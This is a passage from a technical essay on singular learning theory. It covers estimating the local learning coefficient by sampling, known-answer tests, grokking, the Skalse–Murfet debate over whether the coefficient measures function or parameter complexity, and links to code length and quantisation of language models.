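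The free energy at a realistic n still depends on the low-loss volume at a tolerance of about 1/n. This volume affects the posterior, and sampling can measure its effect, even if the volume does not yet follow its limiting power law. In that case, the measured value may differ from the exact λ.

### Estimating λ by sampling

The standard estimator draws parameters from around w* and measures how much higher their loss is on average:

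λ̂ = nβ·(average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

The samples come from a density proportional to

exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²).

The factor β makes the posterior broader, and γ sets the strength of a pull that keeps the samples near w*.

To see why the average gives λ, suppose m = 1 and ignore the randomness of the training set. The volume law implies that the volume between loss levels K and K + dK is proportional to K^(λ−1) dK. After weighting this volume by exp(−nβK), the density of t = nβK is proportional to t^(λ−1)·e^(−t), which has mean λ.

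For large networks, Lau and colleagues draw the samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient on a random minibatch, adds the pull towards w*, and then adds Gaussian noise. Their 2025 version describes several ways this can go wrong:

- If the steps are too small, the sampler explores too little and the estimate is too low.
- If the steps are too large, numerical errors make the estimate too high or the sampler diverges.
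- If the sampler finds parameters with a lower loss than w*, the estimate can be negative.
- If the pull is too strong, it hides the shape of the loss.

The 2025 version also leaves unproved that the estimator with this pull converges to the LLC, and conjectures that it does for suitable γ.

Takio and Suzuki show theoretically that the error of their estimator, and of two earlier ones, shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log n), where n is the sample size. Increasing n from 10⁴ to 10⁸ therefore reduces the error by only about 30%.

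A weak pull is a particular problem when comparing points on one fibre, because the estimate can mix regions with different values of λ. If the sampler starts from (2, 3), (0, 5), the spare unit's incoming weight can drift from 5 to 3 without raising the loss, which brings the sampler to a duplicate line. With γ = 1, a free weight has a standard deviation of 1, so that line is only two standard deviations away.

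### Tests with known answers

Lau and colleagues first tested the estimator in 2023 on small regression models with two parameters, a and b. They generated 1,000 noisy examples of the zero function, estimated λ at the origin, and repeated this ten times.

| Output on input x | Exact λ | Mean SGLD estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab³x | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| ab²x | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
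| bx | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| ax | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

The estimates were below the exact values on average, but models with a lower λ had lower mean estimates. A more careful sampling method also gave averages that were too low.

The same paper directly compares two points that give identical functions. The model's output is (a − 1)(a² + b²)²·x, which is zero for every x at both (1, 0.3) and (0, 0). Up to a constant, its excess loss is the two-parameter loss from above, so λ is 1/2 at (1, 0.3) and 1/4 at (0, 0). In 500 repetitions with 1,000 examples each, the average estimates were in the right order, and the estimates clustered around the exact values. The estimator can therefore detect such a difference, at least in a two-parameter model where the loss has a very different shape at the two points.

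The largest tests used deep linear networks. The 2025 version covers 545 randomly generated networks with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters, and the estimates followed the known learning coefficients closely across this range. But each known coefficient is the minimum over the fibre, so comparing estimates with it is a poor test of whether the estimator detects differences within the fibre. Furman and Lau, who first reported these experiments, caution that the results do not establish the estimator's accuracy for nonlinear networks.

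For a small ReLU network, estimates of λ from SGLD agreed with those from a slower method that uses the full dataset at every step, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests that using minibatches does little harm to the estimates, but the exact λ was not available for comparison.

The ReLU rescaling test compares neural network parameters that implement the same function. It appears in Furman and Lau and in the 2025 version of the LLC paper, but not in the 2023 version. The researchers rescaled two adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimates of the local learning coefficient stayed constant up to statistical error.

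This result required setting different step sizes for the two layers by hand, according to the scale factor. Without this adjustment, the sampler would have needed impractically small steps. But the adjustment makes sampling in the rescaled network much like sampling in the original, so the agreement partly results from the adjustment itself. In practice, a program would have to learn suitable step sizes from the loss.

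### Units that are only nearly dead

The exact λ jumps when a weight reaches zero, but a trained network's spare units rarely have outgoing weights of exactly zero. Suppose changing a unit's incoming weight by δ raises K by v²δ², where v is the unit's outgoing weight. This direction adds 1/2 to λ if v is nonzero, however small, and nothing if v = 0.

The estimator changes gradually instead. Ignoring the randomness of the data, this direction adds

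nβv²/(2nβv² + γ)

to the estimate. With 10,000 examples and γ = 1, that is 0.48 for v = 0.1, 0.09 for v = 0.01 and 0.001 for v = 0.001. With 100 million examples, the unit with v = 0.01 adds 0.50.

An estimate from a real network therefore depends on how close its units are to being dead and on how much data the estimator uses. Two networks whose nearly dead units differ also compute slightly different functions, so their losses no longer cancel exactly. ReLU units that are off on every training example are an exception, although they may switch on for new inputs.

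### Two algorithms that agree on the training data

Wang and Murfet studied small transformers that classify strings of up to 40 brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data leave out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not correctly nested, such as "))((". A model can therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the two numbers are equal.

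The two kinds of network give the same outputs on the training data but differ on the strings omitted from it, where the nesting rule gives "no" and the counting rule gives "yes". Accuracy on these strings is near 1 if a network has learned the nesting rule and near 0 if it has learned the counting rule.

Wang and Murfet tried to change which rule training would produce by changing the LLC of each solution. They proceeded in three steps:

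1. They took 30 trained networks and estimated, for each of 1,024 training strings, how giving that string more weight would change a network's LLC.
2. They looked for strings that affected the two kinds of network differently. "Almost nested" strings, which are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, were predicted to raise the LLC of nesting networks. "Almost equal" strings, whose counts differ by two, were predicted to raise the LLC of counting networks.
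3. They replaced some of the incorrect strings in the training data with many strings of one kind, estimated the LLCs of 15 existing networks on the new data, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Change in estimated LLC | Mean accuracy of new networks on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Rises for nesting networks, hardly changes for counting networks | 0.004 |
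| More "almost equal" strings | Falls for all, most for nesting networks | 0.497 |

When the training data included more "almost nested" strings, all 100 new networks learned to count, as predicted. Adding "almost equal" strings also moved training in the intended direction, but it lowered the LLC of nesting networks instead of raising that of counting networks. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for their method, which assumes very small changes.

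These results fit the idea that training favours a lower λ, but adding thousands of strings that are hard for one rule also changes the gradients throughout training, which could make that rule harder to learn whatever its λ. A useful control would be a dataset that changes training about as much but leaves the difference between the LLCs the same.

### The LLC during grokking

Grokking is a jump in a network's performance on new data long after the network has fitted its training data. Cullen and colleagues trained networks with squaring activations to add two numbers modulo a prime. In their main experiment, the prime was 53, the hidden layer had 1,024 units, and they repeated training 100 times.

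Training accuracy soon reached its maximum, while validation accuracy stayed low for a long time. The estimated LLC then rose to a peak and fell as validation accuracy increased sharply, although the estimates used only training data. The early and late networks give the same outputs on the training examples but different outputs on other pairs of numbers.

The LLC continued to fall after both accuracies had levelled off. Over the same period, an estimate of the total curvature of the loss began to rise, so the falling LLC did not simply reflect a flatter minimum. This part of the experiment comes closer to comparing identical functions, because there are only 53² = 2,809 possible inputs, and two networks that classify all of them correctly give the same answer for every input. But their numerical outputs can still differ, and the loss depends on those outputs.

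Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high λ to a generalising one with a lower λ, but their formulas do not predict this drop. For the main experiment, the formulas give a λ between 2,782.5 and 27,136 for memorisation, and a higher reference value of 80,896 for a typical solution after the network has learned useful features.

The two results are hard to compare because the one for memorisation treats the incoming weights as fixed, while the other lets all weights vary. Cullen and colleagues also note that λ would be lower if the final network used fewer distinct units. By their formula, λ would fall below the upper limit for memorisation only if the network used at most 343 of its 1,024 units. The evidence for a drop in λ therefore comes from the measured curves.

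Their measurements across network sizes suggest that unused units still add to the LLC. The final LLC rose roughly in proportion to hidden-layer width, even though networks of all the widths tested learned to generalise.

### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have compared the LLCs of neural network parameters that compute exactly the same function but are not related by a symmetry. The tanh network with one spare unit would allow a simple test, because its LLCs are known exactly.

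1. Generate noisy data from 2·tanh(3x), with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1.
2. Estimate λ at the duplicated pair (1, 3), (1, 3) and at (2, 3), (0, 10), using the same data and sampler settings. The exact values are 5/4 and 3/2. An incoming weight of 10 keeps the spare unit far from the duplicate lines when γ = 1.
3. Repeat the estimates after swapping the units and flipping their signs. These copies should give the same results up to sampling error.
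4. Repeat the experiment with three inputs. The duplicated pair should then have the higher value, 11/4 instead of 5/2.

The reversal in the last step would help rule out the possibility that the sampler simply gives lower estimates for duplicated units. If single estimates vary about as much as in the regression tests, where the standard deviation was 0.12, 50 independent pairs would give the difference a standard error of about 0.024. The bias of up to 0.11 in those tests is a greater concern, so the experiment should also vary n, γ and the step size.

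One could test whether training favours the lower λ by starting SGD at each point, with noisy labels, and recording how long it stays near each part of the fibre. Weight decay should be off, since it could pull the network towards a part with a higher λ.

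## Does the coefficient measure the complexity of a function or of a parameter?

The LLC is defined at a parameter, because it describes the loss around one point. Taking the smallest LLC among all parameters that implement the same function gives one number per function, but that number still depends on the architecture and the inputs. Prior probability and Kolmogorov complexity are other ways to define a function's complexity, and both can rank functions differently than the smallest LLC does.

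### The smallest coefficient on the fibre

The table gives this smallest value, the learning coefficient, for tanh networks with one input and no biases, when the input values fill an interval. The values follow from the earlier results on spare units.

| Function | One hidden unit | Two hidden units | Three hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Needs one unit, such as 2·tanh(3x) | 1 | 5/4 | 3/2 |
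| Needs two units | cannot compute it | 2 | 9/4 |

The function 2·tanh(3x) has a coefficient of 1 in a one-unit network and 5/4 in a two-unit network, so the function alone does not determine the coefficient. But the functions are in the same order in every column, with a higher λ for those that need more units.

In other models, even the ranking of functions by λ depends on how the parameters encode them. The models a + b³x² and a³ + bx² both compute every function of the form c + dx², and each function corresponds to exactly one parameter in each model. A weight usually contributes 1/2 to λ, but a cubed weight contributes only 1/6 when its value is zero, because K then grows as the sixth power of the weight.

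| Function | λ in a + b³x² | λ in a³ + bx² |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| f(x) = x² | 1 | 2/3 |

The constant function has the lower coefficient in one model and the higher coefficient in the other. Every fibre here is a single point, so the reversal does not depend on which parameter we choose within a fibre.

The coefficient also depends on the input distribution. If the only inputs to a one-unit tanh network are −1 and 1, the zero function and 2·tanh(3x) both have λ = 1/2, so their coefficients no longer differ.

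### Prior probability

Another measure of a function's complexity is how unlikely a random parameter is to compute it. *My impression of singular learning theory*, a forum post, defines complexity this way for networks whose weights are floating-point numbers. Such a network has finitely many possible parameters, and a function is complex if only a small share of them compute it.

With continuous weights, that share is usually zero, so we can instead use the total prior probability V(ε) of the parameters that nearly compute the function, meaning those with K < ε. The function's complexity is then −log V(ε). By the volume law, this grows roughly as λ log(1/ε) as the tolerance ε shrinks, where λ is the learning coefficient. At a fixed tolerance, the constant factor in the volume law can matter more than λ. If V(ε) is ε^(1/2) for one function and 0.001·ε^(1/4) for another, the second function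 has the lower λ but is less probable until ε falls below 10⁻¹².

Prior probability assigns one number to the whole set of parameters that compute a function, so it cannot distinguish between them. A commenter on the post raised this objection with the model θ₁θ₂x. The parameters (0, 0) and (0, 1) both give the zero function, but raising both weights by 0.01 changes the slope to 0.0001 in the first case and 0.0101 in the second. The commenter argued that the post's measure describes which function is likely, while singular learning theory also describes which parameter is likely.

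The post's author replied that more parameters near (0, 0) than near (0, 1) give almost the zero function, so a suitable discretisation would recover the difference. This effect is real but grows slowly as the loss threshold ε shrinks. If both weights lie between −1 and 1 and K = θ₁²θ₂², the square within 0.1 of the origin makes up 1% of the total area, and at ε = 10⁻⁸ it contains 55% of the area where K < ε.

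The author also asked why anyone interested in generalisation needs to know which parameter is more likely. The commenter suggested that training may stop before it reaches a perfect fit, in which case stopping near (0, 0) would give a function closer to the right one than stopping equally near (0, 1).

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. It does not depend on a network architecture or a data distribution, and depends only weakly on the choice of universal computer, so it is much closer than λ to being a property of the function itself. However, no algorithm can calculate it for every function.

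In tanh networks, λ can be low when Kolmogorov complexity is high, and high when it is low. The one-unit network a·tanh(bx) has λ = 1 for all nonzero a and b. A short program can compute the function when the weights are 2 and 3, but the program must be millions of bits long when each weight has a million random digits.

Now consider the sum

tanh(x) + tanh(2x)/2 + tanh(3x)/3 + …

with a million terms. A short program can compute it with a loop. A tanh network with one hidden layer needs a million units, and at that width λ is one million.

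In a forum comment, Murfet describes λ as a lower bound on algorithmic complexity but not a useful approximation of it. For noisy Turing machines, the lower-bound claim rests on a result by Clift and colleagues, which bounds λ from above in terms of the size of a correct program. The million-term sum shows that a similar bound for tanh networks would need a constant that grows with the size of the network.

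### Skalse's polynomial

Neural networks often perform well on new data even when they have enough parameters to fit the training data with functions that would perform badly. Some introductions to singular learning theory suggested an explanation: Bayesian learning favours parameters with a low λ, these compute simple functions, and simple functions generalise well. Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, objected that a low λ need not go with a simple function. The example is a model with 15 parameters:

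f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit a single data point with input 1 and output 1. Skalse considers the constant 1 the best guess because it is the simplest, but says x⁴ has the lowest λ because more parameter changes leave that function unchanged. If θ₁ = 1 and the other fourteen parameters are zero, the model still computes x⁴ after a change to any one of the fourteen. For the model to compute the constant 1, a product of five parameters must equal 1.

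The claim about λ is wrong. If the inputs fill an interval, K behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ, even if its product is zero, because a loss such as (θ₂θ₃)² also has λ = 1/2. So λ is 5/2 for every function the model can compute. The model does favour x⁴, but through the multiplicity, whose highest value on the fibre is 7 for the constant 1 and 11 for x⁴.

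With only the single data point, even the multiplicity is the same at every perfect fit. Changing θ₁ always changes f(1) to first order, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

Prior probability does differ in the direction Skalse expected. Under a standard Gaussian prior, a random parameter is about 40 times as likely to have all five coefficients within 0.1 of those of x⁴ as of those of the constant 1, because a product of five random numbers is often close to zero and rarely close to 1.

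The objection also holds for λ in a different model, a³ + bx², where λ is lower for the function x² than for the constant 1. The theory applies to this model as well as to neural networks, so it can't by itself guarantee that a low λ goes with a simple function.

Skalse's more general argument is about inductive bias, a learner's preference among functions that fit the data equally well. A Bayesian learner's bias comes from the prior and from the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each parameter. Skalse argued that singular learning theory cannot explain generalisation because it abstracts away from both.

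Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ depends on the data distribution, the prior and the parameter-function map, so the theory does take the map into account. Forré also cited Watanabe's λ/n formula for the error of Bayesian prediction. Both points are compatible with Skalse's example. For a specified model and true function, the theory gives a value for λ, but the general theorems do not establish which models have a low λ for the functions that occur in practice.

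Skalse also questioned whether the most singular points dominate the posterior when the loss is not analytic, using the loss min(|x|, |y|). Its zeros form a cross, and the region where the loss is below ε consists of two strips of width 2ε, so λ = 1 and m = 1 at every zero. The crossing therefore has no advantage over the other zeros, unlike in the analytic loss x²y².

### Murfet's reply

Murfet replied that λ measures how much information it takes to refine a nearly correct parameter within a given model, not the complexity of a function independently of a model. The volume law implies that narrowing the choice from parameters with K < 1/n to those with K < 1/(n + 1) takes about λ/n nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Over n examples, these amounts add up to the λ log n term of the free energy, which is 11.5 nats, or 16.6 bits, for λ = 5/4 and n = 10,000.

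Kolmogorov complexity involves no such search. Murfet accepted that someone could design a model in which refinement is hard near a simple function and easy near a complicated one. Skalse agreed with this description of λ, and wrote elsewhere in the discussion that saying a function has a low λ is a type error, because the value depends on the architecture.

Murfet then distinguished two questions about generalisation. The first is how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise well at all, which Murfet thought the theory came close to answering, apart from doubts about the large-n limit, the difference between Bayesian learning and SGD, and some technical conditions. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. Murfet said the known results were far from answering that, and Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism.

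Both sides made concessions. Murfet accepted that introductions to the theory had led some readers to think it explained more than it does, and said that criticism of those introductions was fair. Skalse accepted the theorems, called the polynomial artificial and cherry-picked, and said that a low λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks. Skalse also expected the theory to be useful for studying sudden changes during training.

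They still disagreed about how much the theory contributes to the second question. Murfet cited a formula for the expected loss of a network drawn at random from the posterior:

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n.

Here L₀ is roughly the loss of the best available fit, and ν, the singular fluctuation, is a second constant from Watanabe's theory. The question about neural networks then becomes why L₀, λ and ν are low on natural data. Skalse agreed this was a relevant step but thought studying the parameter-function map directly was more promising.

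### Other replies

Skalse's own explanation of generalisation is that a random parameter of a neural network computes a function f with probability roughly 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and that SGD behaves approximately like random sampling from the parameters that fit the data. Training is then exponentially more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones.

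Another commenter pointed out that one half of the first claim holds for any simple parameter-function map with finitely many parameters. The argument runs as follows:

1. To describe a function, first describe the architecture, then give a code that identifies the function among all those the architecture can compute.
2. If a share P of the parameters compute the function, a code of about −log₂ P bits is enough.
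3. The shortest program cannot be much longer than this description, so K(f) is at most −log₂ P plus a constant that includes the length of the architecture's description.
4. Rearranging this gives P ≤ 2^(−K(f)) times a constant.

Complex functions therefore always have a low prior probability. But the inequality allows simple functions to have a low probability too, as the million-term sum does in a tanh network. The commenter argued that neither Skalse's explanation nor singular learning theory shows why neural networks give low probability to fewer simple functions than other models do.

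Liam Carroll, who wrote one of the introductions that Skalse criticised, called the polynomial pathological and expected λ and Kolmogorov complexity to correlate reasonably well in practice. As evidence, Carroll gave an example in which the posterior gives more weight to a network that uses one hidden unit than to one that uses two. The tanh table supports Carroll's expectation for functions that need different numbers of units, but only for one family of networks.

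Another commenter argued similarly that if a network of width 3 generated the data and the model has width 4, the spare unit gives the parameters extra freedom and lowers λ. Skalse replied that this assumes small networks describe the world well, which is most of what needs explaining.

One commenter came close to the correct calculation for the polynomial, saying that the model has the same kind of symmetry everywhere, whereas neural networks have additional freedom at particular parameters. In the polynomial model, λ is 5/2 at every parameter, and only m varies. The commenter therefore suggested measuring λ relative to the highest value in the model class, and conjectured that these relative values might agree across architectures up to a constant and a monotonic rescaling. Skalse noted that λ is bounded within each model class, so a large enough constant makes this trivially true. Without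 the constant, the conjecture fails for a + b³x² and a³ + bx², because λ ranks some functions in opposite orders in the two models, and no increasing function can reverse an order.

Whether λ is a useful measure of function complexity thus depends on whether the functions that neural networks learn from real data have a low λ and also seem simple by other standards. This is an empirical question. Skalse, Murfet and Carroll all expected some correlation, but the discussion contained no systematic measurements. The broader claim that singular learning theory explains why neural networks generalise persisted after the exchange, and appears in the published summary of Hoogland's 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*.

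### A code for a function

The minimum description length principle treats learning as compression, so the best account of some data is the one that allows the shortest message describing them. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) use this principle in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* to interpret λ in terms of code length.

Suppose a sender and a receiver both know a network's architecture but not the true distribution. The sender transmits n examples in two parts, first a code for a distribution that the network can produce, then the data encoded with that distribution. Urdshals and colleagues construct the code as follows:

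1. Choose finitely many of the model's distributions so that each distribution in the model is within Kullback–Leibler divergence ε of a chosen one.
2. Give each chosen distribution a code of length −log V, where V is the share of parameter space whose distributions are within ε of it.
3. Set ε proportional to 1/n. The approximation then lengthens the encoded data by only a bounded amount in total.
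4. By the volume law, the code for a distribution close to the true one has length λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, up to a bounded term.

This is also how much longer the whole message is than one encoded with the true distribution. A finer grid would lengthen the code for the distribution without shortening the code for the data by a comparable amount, because n examples are too few to distinguish distributions that are much closer together.

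The code describes a function, not a neighbourhood of one parameter. The volume in step 2 includes parameters from the whole parameter space, so all parameters that produce the same distribution share one code. The λ in the theorem is therefore the learning coefficient. It still depends on the architecture, which the sender and receiver agree on in advance.

A code restricted to the neighbourhood of one parameter would use that parameter's LLC instead. For 2·tanh(3x) in the two-unit network, a parameter with a zero outgoing weight has an LLC of 3/2. Using this value instead of the function's 5/4 makes the message about 3.3 bits longer with 10,000 examples. With 100 spare units, the difference can reach about 600 bits. A sender who only wants to transmit the data would never use the longer code, since the receiver needs the function and not a particular set of weights.

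### Compressing trained networks

Urdshals and colleagues also relate λ to quantisation, which stores each weight with limited precision. This argument concerns the LLC at a particular parameter. They compare the volume of one grid cell with the low-loss volume around the parameter and conclude that each weight needs about

(λ/d)·log₂(1/ε)

bits to keep the excess loss below ε, where d is the number of weights.

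They present this as a less formal argument, and comparing volumes can give the wrong answer. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives about 10 bits per weight for K = x² + y² and about 5 for K = x². But if both weights use the same grid spacing, x needs about 10 bits in both cases. The total number of bits falls for K = x² only if the compression method can use fewer bits for y, which has no effect on the loss in that case.

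They compressed language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using checkpoints saved during training. They limited the weights to a range, rounded them to an evenly spaced grid, and found the smallest number of grid intervals that kept the increase in loss to 0.5. For the models in the main comparison, this number was linearly related to the estimated LLC (R² = 0.98) after they excluded some checkpoints from the fit. For further models, the relation was also linear over some ranges of checkpoints.

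The formula predicts that the number of bits, the logarithm of the number of intervals, rises linearly with λ. The paper describes its results both as linear in bits and as linear in the number of intervals. The tolerance of 0.5 is also large for a formula about the limit of small ε.

Urdshals and colleagues regard the close relation as an independent check on LLC estimates for large transformers, where nobody knows the true values. The estimates appear to track something relevant to compression. But the LLC and the number of intervals both rose during training, so anything else that rose steadily would also have correlated with them. Different checkpoints also compute different functions, so the experiments can't separate the complexity of a function from that of a parameter.

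Comparing parameters on one fibre would separate them, but how easily a network can be quantised depends on details of the parameter that λ ignores. In the earlier ReLU example with loss ½(uv − 1)², the rescaled copies (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same λ. But if rounding raises each weight by 0.1, the loss rises to 0.02 at the first and 0.52 at the second.

### Sensitivity to implementation

The local learning coefficient λ can differ between two parameters that implement the same function. This is a defect if the aim is to predict a network's outputs, but it can be an advantage for studying the network's internal structure, because a measure that depended only on the function would have the same value for both implementations.

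Murfet makes this case in connection with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Training can produce many weight settings with the same low loss and safety test scores, and developers need to know which will behave as intended in new situations. Murfet proposes λ as a natural quantity to examine because it affects which of these settings the posterior concentrates around. λ is most useful for this purpose if the networks differ on inputs outside the tests, because two networks that agree on every possible input will behave the same way until someone changes their weights.

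Murfet also reports three stages of training, one in language models and two in small transformers trained on linear regression, in which the LLC falls while the loss stays roughly constant. The loss curve alone would arguably not have revealed a change in the model. But a function can change while its average loss stays constant, so the fall in the LLC may reflect a change in the model's outputs as well as in how it computes them.

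Researchers can also exploit the LLC's dependence on data. Murfet describes refined versions of the LLC that vary only some of the weights or use only some of the data. In a transformer with three million parameters, the weight-restricted version tracked how attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, diverged from one another. Measurements on computer code reflected the partial specialisation of some heads in code. In episode *38.2* of the AXRP podcast, Filan (2024) interviews Jesse Hoogland about using this refined LLC to find a new circuit in language models.

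A more direct example would be self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when one part fails. If two weight settings compute the same function, Murfet expects the one with self-repair to have the lower λ, because its behaviour is more robust to small changes in the weights. Murfet calls this an untested intuition.

The tanh results show why λ is hard to interpret as the complexity of an implementation. Whether a duplicated unit or a zero outgoing weight gives the lower λ depends on the number of inputs, so we can't infer from λ alone which of two networks has duplicated units. Implementations with the same λ can also differ in structure, as the programs for detectA showed.

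For a fixed architecture and input distribution, we can still separate the two kinds of complexity by writing λ at a parameter as the function's learning coefficient, which is the smallest λ on the whole fibre, plus an excess that depends on how the parameter computes the function. In the two-unit network, λ = 3/2 at the zero outgoing weight, so the function's coefficient is 5/4 and the excess is 1/4. The excess is zero at the duplicated pair. We can calculate the excess only if we know the function's coefficient, which is known for some small networks but not for large trained ones.
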